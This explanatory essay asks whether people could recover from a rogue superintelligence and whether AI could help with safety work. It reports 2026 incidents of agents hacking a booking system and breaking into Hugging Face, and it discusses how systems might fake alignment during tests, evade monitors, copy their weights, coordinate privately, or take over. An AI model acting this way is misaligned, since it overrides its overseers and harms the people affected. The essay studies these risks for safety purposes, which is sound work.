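# Can advanced AI manage the risk of a rogue superintelligence, and could people recover if control failed?

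## The two questions and the terms they need

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody is known to have built one, but since the 1960s mathematicians and computer scientists have written about how people might control such a system. In a 1965 article quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper's *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

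That condition raises two questions. If the machine turned out not to be docile, could people repair the damage, or would the first such failure leave them no chance to recover? And could advanced AI itself help to manage the danger, as Good supposed when he expected the machine to tell people how to control it? Good recommended building the machine only on that condition, which Gizmodo points out is often dropped by writers who quote the passage. They also tend to leave out his opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

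Five years before Good, Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, considered machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he warned that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Speed and irrevocability are separate problems, since people may be able to undo a failure that was too fast to stop, or have time to stop one that they could never undo. Wiener was worried about machines that combine both. He also gave a reason to doubt that people could get the docility on which Good would later rely. He compared the machine to a slave whose owner wants him both clever and obedient, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

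### Superintelligence, rogue AI, loss of control, alignment

Later definitions of superintelligence stay close to Good's. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) uses the term for systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. He leaves open whether they would develop from today's language models or from something else.

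US government documents of late 2026 use the word differently. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI. Agencies do not have to revise older regulations or contracts, so both terms are in use. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) includes a warning that this could cause confusion, because researchers reserve the word for AI that is better than people at every conceivable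 task. An "SI agent" in a federal guidance document is an AI agent, meaning a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human intervention.

A rogue AI is an AI system that both acts against the intentions of its developers and users and operates outside their control. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* recounts a reported case in which an Australian man asked an agent to get him into a full Pilates class, and the agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation. The man had not intended that, but nothing in the account suggests that he could not have switched the agent off. In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, cautioned against treating every such incident as evidence of rogue AI.

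Misuse is a separate problem. On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on AI agents that get out of control during training or testing. The agencies call such an event an "SI control incident". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agent's actions must be significant, compromise the operator's limits or oversight, and be "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed them. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a text it reads, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so the definition excludes them. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects to this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*,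 and the origin of the command may make little difference to the owner of a breached computer. But it matters a great deal when choosing a remedy, because even a perfectly obedient system can carry out an attacker's commands.

Nielsen goes further and argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give whoever uses it, not rogue superintelligence itself. One such user might be a doomsday cult that wants a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. If he is right, people could solve the problem of rogue AI and still face a catastrophe.

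The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, defined loss of control in its first thematic brief, of September 2026. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes it as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The term refers to people's ability to control a system rather than to how the system behaves. People can still be able to shut down an agent that has gone rogue for an hour, and they can lose the ability to stop a system that has so far done nothing they object to.

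Journalists and incident trackers often use the phrase more loosely. The Hindustan Times applies it to actions outside a system's intended rules that make the system difficult to stop, steer or reverse. It cites a count by the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience of an average of 11.3 "loss-of-control incidents" a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. The count covers separate episodes, most of which provide little evidence about whether people could regain control of a far more capable system.

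Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* contrasts it with external control and security, where researchers put limits around the system instead of shaping its objectives. Good's sentence includes both, since his machine is docile and people also keep it under control. The distinction matters for repair because people can switch off and study a misbehaving system if the external limits hold, but may be unable to do either if those limits fail too.

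### Three grades of failure

Failures differ in what people can still do afterwards. The least severe are incidents that people can repair. In July 2026, for example, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company contained the intrusion, and Scientific American reported that the damage disclosed at the time consisted of several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets.

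A much more severe outcome is a catastrophe that survivors can repair. Nielsen describes events that kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people without causing extinction directly. To repair the damage, survivors need knowledge, food and working tools. The AI system that caused the catastrophe must also have stopped, or at least be weak enough for them to stop it.

A failure is irreversible if nobody is left who can correct it. Extinction is the obvious form, but people could also survive with no power to change their situation. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, distinguishes a global catastrophe from "permanent human disempowerment". The number of deaths is therefore a poor guide to whether a failure is irreversible. If an AI system took over every government without killing anyone and could never be removed, that would be an irreversible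 failure. A plague that killed a billion people would not count as one if the survivors were free to rebuild.

It may be impossible to tell the upper two grades apart while events are under way. As Nielsen notes, a catastrophe can set off war or the breakdown of infrastructure, which can then complete the destruction. Warning scales do not settle which grade applies either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* contains a scale that runs from Level 0, the normal operation of AI systems, to Level 5, a "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms". Because the scale grades how far control has broken down, a laboratory could reach Level 5 with a system that outsiders could still switch off at the power supply, which would make the failure repairable.

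The grades matter because people have mostly made technology safe by fixing it after it went wrong. Nielsen calls this a "just-in-time" strategy and cites governments' response to the ozone hole through the Montreal Protocol. He expects the strategy to work well for AI in the short term but to become harder to defend later, because it depends on capabilities growing slowly enough for institutions to adapt. An irreversible failure would leave no chance to adapt. The main dispute is whether the failure of a superintelligence would be irreversible.

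### The steps of recovery

Recovery has five parts, and people can succeed at some and fail at others. Detection is finding out that something has gone wrong. Containment stops the spread, eradication removes every copy of the rogue system, and restoration returns damaged systems to a state that people can trust. Learning means finding the cause and changing practice so that the failure does not recur. The US guidance of October 2026 follows a similar order (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report) and includes containment and eradication in the response step.

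Detection can take much longer than the act itself. The Mitiga co-founder, writing in TechRadar, cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia, which nobody noticed for 72 days. That model had no evident need to hide, and a system that was trying to hide could presumably go unnoticed for longer. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes one measure that the US agencies suggest, "canaries", which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something it should not be able to reach.

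Ordinary containment starts by cutting the affected machine off from the network. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed the limits of this approach at a NIST workshop in May 2026. An agent can work through many tools and connected services at once, so isolating one machine may not stop it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Responders may also have to revoke the passwords and permissions it uses. Participants also warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can react, a concern Wiener raised sixty-six years earlier. According to the workshop report, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the usual response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

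Eradication is harder for AI than for most machinery because an AI model is a file. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, are enough to run the model again on suitable hardware, and shutting down the original does not affect copies elsewhere. The US agencies give special attention to the copying of weights and to models running where nobody monitors them. National Law Review also reports that they advise restricting "persistence" mechanisms, such as code that an agent plants to restart itself or reopen access later.

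The agencies advise operators to confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work before restarting the agents. To do that, operators need a record or a tool that the agent could not have altered, and the longer the agent was outside their control, the fewer of those there are. Investigators also need the model and its surroundings intact to learn what happened. The Vanguard USA notes that the agencies ask operators to preserve both as far as an investigation requires, so even the people who most want every copy deleted have a reason to keep one. Even with this evidence, an incident is difficult to reproduce because an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions.

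All of this advice concerns AI agents in training or testing, in a world where companies, networks and government agencies still function. It is a useful list of the work involved, but not evidence that the work would succeed against a superintelligence.

### Four jobs for AI

Good imagined that the machine would explain how to control it. People have since proposed other jobs for AI, and the proposals fall into four types.

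Safety research is closest to Good's idea, because AI systems would work out how to align more capable ones. Such help is clearly needed. The Hindustan Times quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, as writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Supervision means that AI systems watch other AI systems at work and raise an alarm or block an action. People cannot read everything that thousands of agents do, so some of the watching has to be automatic. The US agencies recommend a related use, in which operators have both people and AI systems attack the operators' own monitors to find gaps. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies add that operators should have AI systems test controls only where an action outside the assignment could not harm critical systems.

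Defence would make the world's systems harder to attack, whether the attacker is a person or an AI. AI might, for instance, find and repair weaknesses in software or help screen orders for dangerous genetic material. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 directs US agencies to harden federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks. Nielsen is not persuaded that defence will keep up, but he thinks the best sceptical reply to his worries includes the point that people will also have superintelligence on their side.

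Response after a failure would mean using AI to trace the copies of a rogue system, cut them off and rebuild what they damaged. The argument for it is again speed, since human responders may be too slow.

The jobs call for different amounts of trust. People can examine a research result for months before acting on it, although they may still miss an error beyond their understanding. A supervising system makes decisions continuously, with little human review. An AI responder would need wide access to other people's computers and permission to act immediately, and people would have to grant both just after another AI system had escaped their control. Defence depends least on knowing which AI systems are trustworthy, because a weakness that has really been fixed stays fixed, no matter who found it.

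### What counts as evidence

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so all the evidence on the two questions is indirect. Arguments and formal models can show what follows from a set of assumptions, and often which assumption matters most to the conclusion, but they cannot establish that the assumptions are true. People have learned a good deal about how safeguards fail from disasters and repairs involving other technologies. However, a superintelligence might plan against the people repairing the damage, which a reactor or a virus does not do.

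Researchers can repeat experiments on existing AI systems and measure the results, such as how often a weaker model catches a stronger one's mistakes, but these systems are far from superintelligent. The incidents of 2026 are closer to the case of a rogue superintelligence in one respect, because agents evaded actual safeguards without anyone directing the individual steps. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The panel holds that stopping the July activity neither shows that people will keep control of more capable agents nor predicts that they will lose it.

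Contingency studies examine what people could physically do about a rogue AI that had spread, such as shutting down networks or power, and what they would lose by doing so. Their estimates depend on assumptions about the AI's capabilities. In crisis exercises, people respond to an invented emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises on a loss of control at an AI laboratory, in April and June 2025, and concluded that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind the capabilities of current and near-future models. Such exercises can expose a missing telephone number or an unclear chain of command, but they can't show what a superintelligence would do, because a person has to invent its moves. Forecasts collect the judgement of people who know the field or have a good record of prediction elsewhere, but nothing has yet happened that could show which of them judge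 this risk well.

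## The argument that a failure could not be repaired

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that trial and error does not work for a disaster that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, because nobody could use the lesson afterwards. He listed a badly programmed superintelligence as one possible cause.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built an argument about AI development on this point. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone, he wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". A critical try is a deployment whose failure would be irreversible. Yudkowsky returned to the idea in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (4 May 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.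 His argument has three premises:

1. Developers will at some point run an AI system that could, if it tried, prevent people from correcting it.
2. In every test that people are sure to survive, the system cannot do this. The tests therefore differ from the real case in the respect that matters most.
3. Methods often fail when people first use them under new conditions.

If all three are true, the methods that kept weaker systems safe may fail the first time people's survival depends on them, and there may be no chance to try again.

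### From a safe test to the real case

The premise about correction concerns what a system could do, whatever its aims. Yudkowsky's examples in *AGI Ruin* include a system that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and one that can manipulate people as if they were machinery. Such a system has, or could soon get, a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which one actor, or several acting together, could overpower everyone else. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, one of Yudkowsky's best-known critics, accepts this much in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over the future if extremely powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere.

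Yudkowsky explains the premise about tests with an everyday case. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether you could trust him with a billion. He is the same person both times, but he can tell when stealing would pay. Researchers have the same difficulty with an AI system. If they are sure to survive an experiment, the system cannot overpower them, and a system that reasons well will infer that. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people train or test a system and those in which they use it. No safe experiment can remove this particular shift, because an experiment is safe only if the system cannot overpower the researchers.

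A comment below the essay, apparently by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes several ways in which the shift could matter. A system may recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. Rockets and cars can't do this, so engineers can test them realistically far more easily. A system may also behave sincerely during the tests and change later. If a huge number of copies run a research programme and argue with one another all day, they will meet ideas that never came up in testing, and they may end up with different goals. Developers also tend to change many things at once between models, and in rocketry even small design changes have caused major failures. A reliable way of catching deceptive systems would therefore help a great deal, but it would not remove the problem.

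Researchers could try to bring out dangerous behaviour early, in a system too weak to do harm. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that this would work only if they could foresee all the really dangerous problems, produce each of them in a weak system, and find solutions there that still hold in a strong one. He doubted that anyone could do all of this. Christiano is more hopeful. He thinks researchers can study in advance how an AI system might fake good behaviour, which is the problem most likely to hide the others. In his view, solving it would let them observe the remaining problems, while failing to solve it means everyone dies, whatever else is true.

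Yudkowsky supports the premise about new methods with historical cases, mainly two NASA space probes and France's Maginot Line. He adds that good engineers succeed partly because they turn down projects they do not understand. For example, an aerospace engineer would refuse to design a contagious virus that stops ageing, since science has no good theory of what such a virus would look like. He thinks people understand ageing much better than they understand what goes on inside a language model. His historical cases show that careful people can fail at a new task, but he picked them because they ended in failure, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such tasks fail.

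Irreversibility does not by itself make a failure likely. In a 2024 discussion of critical tries, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a person who sips from a new bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker would have no chance to learn from the mistake, so the sip is a critical try. Nobody worries about it because poison is so unlikely. He also points out that people sometimes get a very complex task right the first time, as with the moon landing, after practising under conditions similar enough to the real ones. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on showing that safe experiments on AI are not similar enough to the real conditions, though irreversibility makes an error on this point more harmful.

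### Four ways to lose the chance of repair

A failure would most obviously be beyond repair if it killed the people who could repair it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI system that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, persuades someone to mix the resulting proteins, and uses them to build microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. Christiano thinks events are very unlikely to unfold this way. He expects that before any AI system could do this, less capable ones would have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research. He does not suggest, however, that people would survive such an attack.

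People could also survive a failure but lose what they need to repair it. A faulty software update once cut off the Viking 1 lander on Mars from all further updates, including any that could have fixed the fault. With AI, repair depends on monitors, shutdown mechanisms and the researchers who decide what to train next, among other things. Kokotajlo's comment describes a system that pretends to be aligned, passes its own values on to its successor, and then takes over first the company and later the world. By the time anyone noticed the misalignment, the systems people relied on to correct it would be misaligned too.

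A third possibility is that nobody can recall the copies. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines a computer virus built around a language model that spreads so widely that people could remove it only by searching every computer with more than 16 gigabytes of memory. The virus would be permanent, but people might be able to live with it, as they do with many ordinary viruses. It would be an irreversible failure only if the copies could also stop people from limiting or repairing the harm.

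Finally, society may come to depend on AI so heavily that people cannot stop using it without serious harm. Carlsmith expects military and computer security to increase this dependence, because a country that faces AI-run hackers or an AI-run army may need AI systems of its own. Christiano thinks that AI's share of the world's intellectual work could go from a tiny minority to a large majority within a few years. Shutting AI down would then remove much of the expertise that people needed to recover from the shutdown, even if no AI system resisted. This is also the loss that people have the best chance of reversing, provided they have enough time to relearn what they handed over to AI.

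In all four cases the damage may be much easier to do than to undo. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare it to the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond. Anyone can make ripples, but cancelling them would take extremely precise movements, and even greater precision as they spread. The comparison illustrates the difficulty but doesn't measure it, and people have repaired many kinds of damage without reversing every effect.

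Irreversibility also comes in degrees. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay finds the phrase "one chance" misleading, since the founder of a failed company can always start another. But the founder will have less money and a worse reputation. Similarly, people could be able to try again after a bad AI failure, but in a poorer and more dangerous world.

A deployment is not a critical try as long as people can still stop it if it goes wrong. But Carlsmith warns that the first critical try could happen without anyone recognising it, and a system that intended to resist would have strong reason to keep people from noticing.

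### Whether people could avoid critical tries

Carlsmith asks whether people have to let AI systems reach a decisive strategic advantage. His answer depends on how a takeover could happen. One system might be able to take over without help from any other AI, or several might be able to do it by coordinating. Many systems might also push people out of power without coordinating, because each sought power for its own reasons, and this could happen quickly or slowly.

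Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid a world in which one AI system could take over alone. The rest of the world would have to stay strong enough to defeat any single system. But much of that strength would probably come from other AI systems, so this precaution could bring people closer to a world in which several systems could take over together. People might prevent that by denying the systems any private way to communicate, though he expects this to be difficult if the systems are highly superintelligent.

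Cutting off communication between systems would not help against those that seek power separately. A war or a natural disaster could give many of them an opportunity at the same moment, and one system's attempt could prompt others. If the attempts come six months apart, people may have recovered from one before the next begins, but they may not have if the attempts come within days of each other. Carlsmith therefore thinks a slow series of attempts is easier to avoid than a fast one.

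Yudkowsky argues that such plans do not remove the problem. An aeroplane's wings hold it up, he writes, but they do not abolish its weight, and if a plan for preventing ruin fails, the result is still ruin. He is right that any safeguard can fail, but he treats humanity's whole effort to build superintelligence as a single try, whereas Carlsmith looks for particular moments at which AI systems could take over. If no system can take over alone, people can survive the failure of any one of them and learn from it, though the whole effort could still end in disaster.

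In his comment, Kokotajlo suggests ways to weaken both parts of the problem. Developers can make a deployment less critical by adding layers of monitoring and rewarding AI systems for cooperation, so that a mistake does less harm. They can make it less of a first try by testing the system in realistic conditions that it cannot distinguish from real use. Both changes are matters of degree, as is the main dispute about Yudkowsky's argument.

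### How much carries over from weaker systems

Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He points out that researchers can already make progress by ordinary trial and error. They can study small-scale models of alignment failures, work on open theoretical questions, and aim for existing standards in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

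Christiano worries more that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late. He concludes that irreversibility makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but affects the science much less. Sam Marks, then a mathematics student moving into alignment research, agreed that talk of a "first critical try" understated what people could learn from non-critical tries.

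In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky denies that he ever told people to learn nothing from earlier systems. NASA had learned a great deal from earlier probes before it lost a new one, and he asks whether people will have learned enough. One of his defenders in the comments compares the critics to someone who hears a painter ask whether this month's sales will cover the rent and replies that selling paintings brings in money, which is true but does not answer the question.

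Marks's current view, set out in the same discussion, is that at each level of AI capability there is some probability of a catastrophe from which people could not recover. He writes that work done beforehand with weaker systems can change that probability substantially, so a forecast that leaves it out will be much worse. This work includes alignment research, making the world harder to attack, and getting as much useful labour as possible out of the weaker systems. Its effect depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks thinks Yudkowsky has described many ways this preparation could fail but has not answered the best reasons for expecting it to help. They disagree about how much carries over from weak systems to strong ones, though neither claims that everything does or that nothing does. The essay contains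 no measurement that could settle the disagreement.

The main reason for optimism is that AI changes gradually. Christiano sees nothing in current methods that would require a sudden leap from low to high intelligence, because developers keep training their systems as capability rises. According to the forum post *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, alignment methods only have to carry over from each model to the next, such as from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and then to GPT-5.5, rather than from GPT-3 straight to GPT-5.4.

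Yudkowsky replies that a continuous process can still be too fast for anyone to learn from it. A German invasion that crossed the border one battalion at a time did not give France time to rebuild its defences between battalions. Small steps could also hide the point at which a system becomes able to defeat its overseers. The versions just before and just after that point may be nearly identical in every test, yet only the later one has anything to gain from rebellion. A commenter on the 2026 post similarly warns against relying on an opponent not to act before the defenders have caught up with its latest improvement. The commenter also doubts that developers are handling the small steps well, citing OpenAI's o3 model, which had a reputation for lying.

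The steps also may not stay small. Christiano defines a slow transition as one in which economic output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Another commenter on the post reports that Christiano recently put the probability of this at only 40%. If AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI, people could have less time to study each generation while the differences between generations grow.

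Training may make it harder for a system to hide its abilities. Christiano argues that developers constantly reward impressive results, so training tends to eliminate systems that hold back. An AI that could design advanced nanotechnology would therefore follow earlier systems that had done something almost as impressive, which would give people some warning. But this is evidence about abilities, and the danger also depends on motives. Christiano accepts that, above some level of capability, systems with very different motives would all perform well in training, because good performance protects their influence. A weaker system's good performance might then be little help in predicting what a stronger one would do with real power.

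The optimistic forum post *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* adds that the first critical try need not be the first attempt at a method. Engineers do not build the same bridge a hundred times to test its safety, and physicists established before the first nuclear explosion that it would not set fire to the atmosphere. Limits on a weak system can also hold for a strong one. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the best human players of Go, still played only Go as it improved. A commenter replied that this would not be true of a system designed to be general. The bridge and the bomb are also weak examples, because in both cases people had a theory that covered the new conditions. For AI, researchers would need an account of why a system behaves well that also explains how it would behave if it could take control from people.

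Some methods already show signs of working less well on stronger models. A commenter on the 2026 post reads Anthropic's recent safety reports as showing that confidence in its models' alignment is falling. The commenter writes that Anthropic's methods for finding out whether a model has consistently bad aims depend partly on the model being unable to hide them, and that models are getting closer to being able to. This is one reader's interpretation, but the same problem applies to any test that works only because the system is too weak to cheat. Such a test will stop working as the system improves, and its results may look better when it fails.

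Researchers can measure part of what carries over between models by using one model to predict how safety methods will perform on the next, and then checking. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay says it would be important evidence if safety researchers at the leading companies could learn a great deal from model to model. A long run of accurate predictions would greatly strengthen the optimists' case, but it would not include a model that was able to prevent its own correction unless the researchers had already been through a critical try.

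### The case for early, small failures

If people can learn from small failures but not from the largest ones, it may be better to fail early. Cappelen and colleagues conclude from this that safety measures could make matters worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk for her grip. The chalk would not prevent the fall but would let her climb higher first, so someone who cared about her should refuse.

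Their argument about AI has the same structure. They assume that a serious failure, one that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, will happen at some point. They also assume that the outcome will probably be worse if AI is more powerful when it first fails, and that safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. People should not do what they expect to make things worse, so they should not adopt those measures. The argument does not rule out measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not grow more dangerous over time. The philosophers offer the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which assumption is false.

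Cappelen and colleagues doubt the optimistic reply that safety may improve faster than the danger grows, because every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people or devices, and each further step towards perfect reliability is harder than the last. Using AI for protection might let safety keep pace with the danger, but even a brief period when it fell behind could be disastrous.

They also object to softening the fall instead of preventing it, because softening measures rely on the same fallible people and may delay the failure until the system is stronger. They make an exception for handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber go up and also let her slow her fall. Some AI safety measures could similarly make failure both less likely and less harmful.

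Another objection is that people learn from failures, so the first one should not be judged in isolation. Cappelen and colleagues answer that reasoning that is right about one climb is right about every climb. They admit they have no decisive reply to someone who believes only a severe failure would persuade people to stop climbing altogether, though they consider that belief naive.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that a serious failure is certain. If a safety measure has a good chance of preventing the failure altogether, the comparison with chalk is wrong. The argument is more persuasive about measures that remove the visible signs of a fault but leave its cause in place. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky warned that a problem developers have patched in a weak system may return in a strong one. Such a patch would resemble the chalk, because developers would lose a warning that did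 little harm and continue to a more dangerous level. However, an early failure is useful only if people respond to it, because if they ignore it, they suffer the harm it causes and can still expect the larger failure.

### Several critical tries

People may face more than one critical try. Kokotajlo's comment describes a series of AI generations, each building and testing the next. An aligned generation could produce a misaligned successor by mistake, so success at one stage would not guarantee success at the next.

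If each try carries the same risk *p* and the risks are independent, the probability of surviving *n* tries is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a risk of 1% per try, people would have an 82% chance of surviving 20 critical tries. At 5%, the chance would be 36%. To have a 90% chance, they would have to keep the risk of each try to about 0.5%.

Kokotajlo's own figures are much higher. He guesses that a single critical try would have about a one in three chance of failure if the usual human overconfidence were the only problem. With two independent tries of that kind, the chance of at least one failure would be 56%. When he adds secrecy, poor understanding of how AI works and competition between companies, he puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies carry on with their present plans. These are personal judgements. His estimate of the overall danger is lower, because governments might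 agree on rules that change those plans.

The assumption of independence can also make the outlook seem worse than it is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the method behind all 20 systems is unsound, and that otherwise all of them are safe. People would then have a 95% chance of surviving the whole series, rather than the 36% implied by independence. The odds also improve if the risk falls as people learn. If it starts at 5% and each success halves the next risk, they would have about a 90% chance of surviving all 20 tries.

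It is also unclear whether the series ever ends. Marks expects a limited number of rounds, after which people will either have suffered a catastrophe or have handed over to AI systems that can handle whatever comes next. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay is less confident, because even well-meaning AI systems would keep building successors for a very long time, and every generation would have to get it right. If the risk per generation never fell below some fixed level, however small, a catastrophe would eventually become almost certain.

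### The value of waiting

Irreversibility can also change the decision about when to deploy a system. In an invented example, a system has a 90% chance of being sound and a 10% chance of being unsound. If it is sound, it produces benefits worth 1 unit a year from deployment until a date ten years from now. If it is unsound, deploying it causes a failure. Developers can deploy it immediately, or spend a year testing it and lose that year's benefits. They will not deploy it if the test finds a fault.

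If an irreversible failure causes a loss of 50, deploying now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If people can repair the failure and limit the total loss to 5, deploying now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. Waiting for a perfect test is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 in both cases, because the developers never deploy an unsound system.

| Choice | Irreversible failure (cost 50) | Repairable failure (cost 5) |
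|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 4 | 8.5 |
| Wait a year for a perfect test | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Wait a year for a test that catches a share *d* of unsound systems | 3.1 + 5*d* | 7.6 + 0.5*d* |

Delaying deployment to run a perfect test loses an expected 0.9. The test avoids an expected loss of 5 if a failure is irreversible, but only 0.5 if it is repairable. So the developers should wait if they could not repair a failure, and otherwise deploy now.

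No test of a superintelligence would be perfect, and the dispute about weaker systems becomes a dispute here about *d*, the share of unsound systems that the test catches. When the failure is irreversible, waiting is better than deploying now only if *d* is greater than 0.18. A test could miss even this seemingly low threshold against the systems that matter most, which are those that behave well because they recognise the test. False alarms raise the threshold, so if the test also rejects one sound system in ten, it has to catch at least 34% of the unsound ones.

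If the possible loss is much larger, at 1,000, spending a year on testing is better than deploying now as long as the test catches at least about 1% of unsound systems. But deploying the system after the test is still worse than never deploying it unless the test catches at least about 92% of them.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore, when its future value was uncertain. They showed that even a decision maker who does not mind risk should give less weight to the expected benefits of development, because building on the land removes the chance to act on later information. Their result depends on that information arriving. In the example above, a year of waiting with a useless test is worth 3.1, which is less than deploying at once.

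Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may also cause a disaster, and society learns about the danger over time. After a disaster, some industries may depend on the technology too heavily to give it up. It is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all the damage.

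The model is less reassuring if the danger is a scheming AI, meaning one that strategically pursues a hidden objective. Years without a disaster are a good reason to worry less about a technology that has no aims of its own. But a scheming AI could deliberately avoid causing a disaster until society had adopted it widely enough for a takeover to succeed.

Waiting a year may also fail to delay deployment, because other developers could go ahead. Yudkowsky guessed in *AGI Ruin* that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Suppose a rival might deploy an equally doubtful system during the year of testing, and that deploying first would prevent this. If the test is perfect and an irreversible failure counts as a loss of 50, waiting is worth 8.1 − 5*q*, where *q* is the probability that the rival deploys. Waiting remains the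 better choice as long as *q* is below 82%.

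## The argument over letting AI do the safety research

Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to work out how to make the next system safe, and human researchers are few and slow. In automated alignment research, AI systems would do most of this work. The plan starts with an AI system that is about as good at alignment research as the best people and safe enough to use. Researchers run many copies of it to work out how to align a somewhat more capable successor. If the results pass their checks, they deploy the successor, which does the same for the generation after it. At each stage, people and their AI helpers only have to align a system slightly more capable than the ones they already trust, so nobody has to know in advance how to align a superintelligence.

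### From a blog post to a company programme

Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed using AI to help with safety research in March 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He called such a helper a "minimal viable product" for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. He thought people might be unable to find a full solution unaided but still able to build a helper that speeds up the search. He also thought that judging ideas is often easier than having them, so researchers could ask a model for a hundred proposals, or a million, and keep the best. Much of the later dispute is about an objection raised by a commenter on a forum copy of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, who said that searching for proposals that look promising to a human reviewer also encourages the wrong kind of proposal.

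In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike and two colleagues presented the plan as OpenAI's own. They expected human researchers to spend more and more of their time reviewing AI systems' research instead of doing their own. In their view, an AI system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields to help, and it wouldn't need unrestricted internet access. They also admitted that even the least capable system able to help might be too dangerous to use if misaligned, in which case OpenAI would get little help from its own systems.

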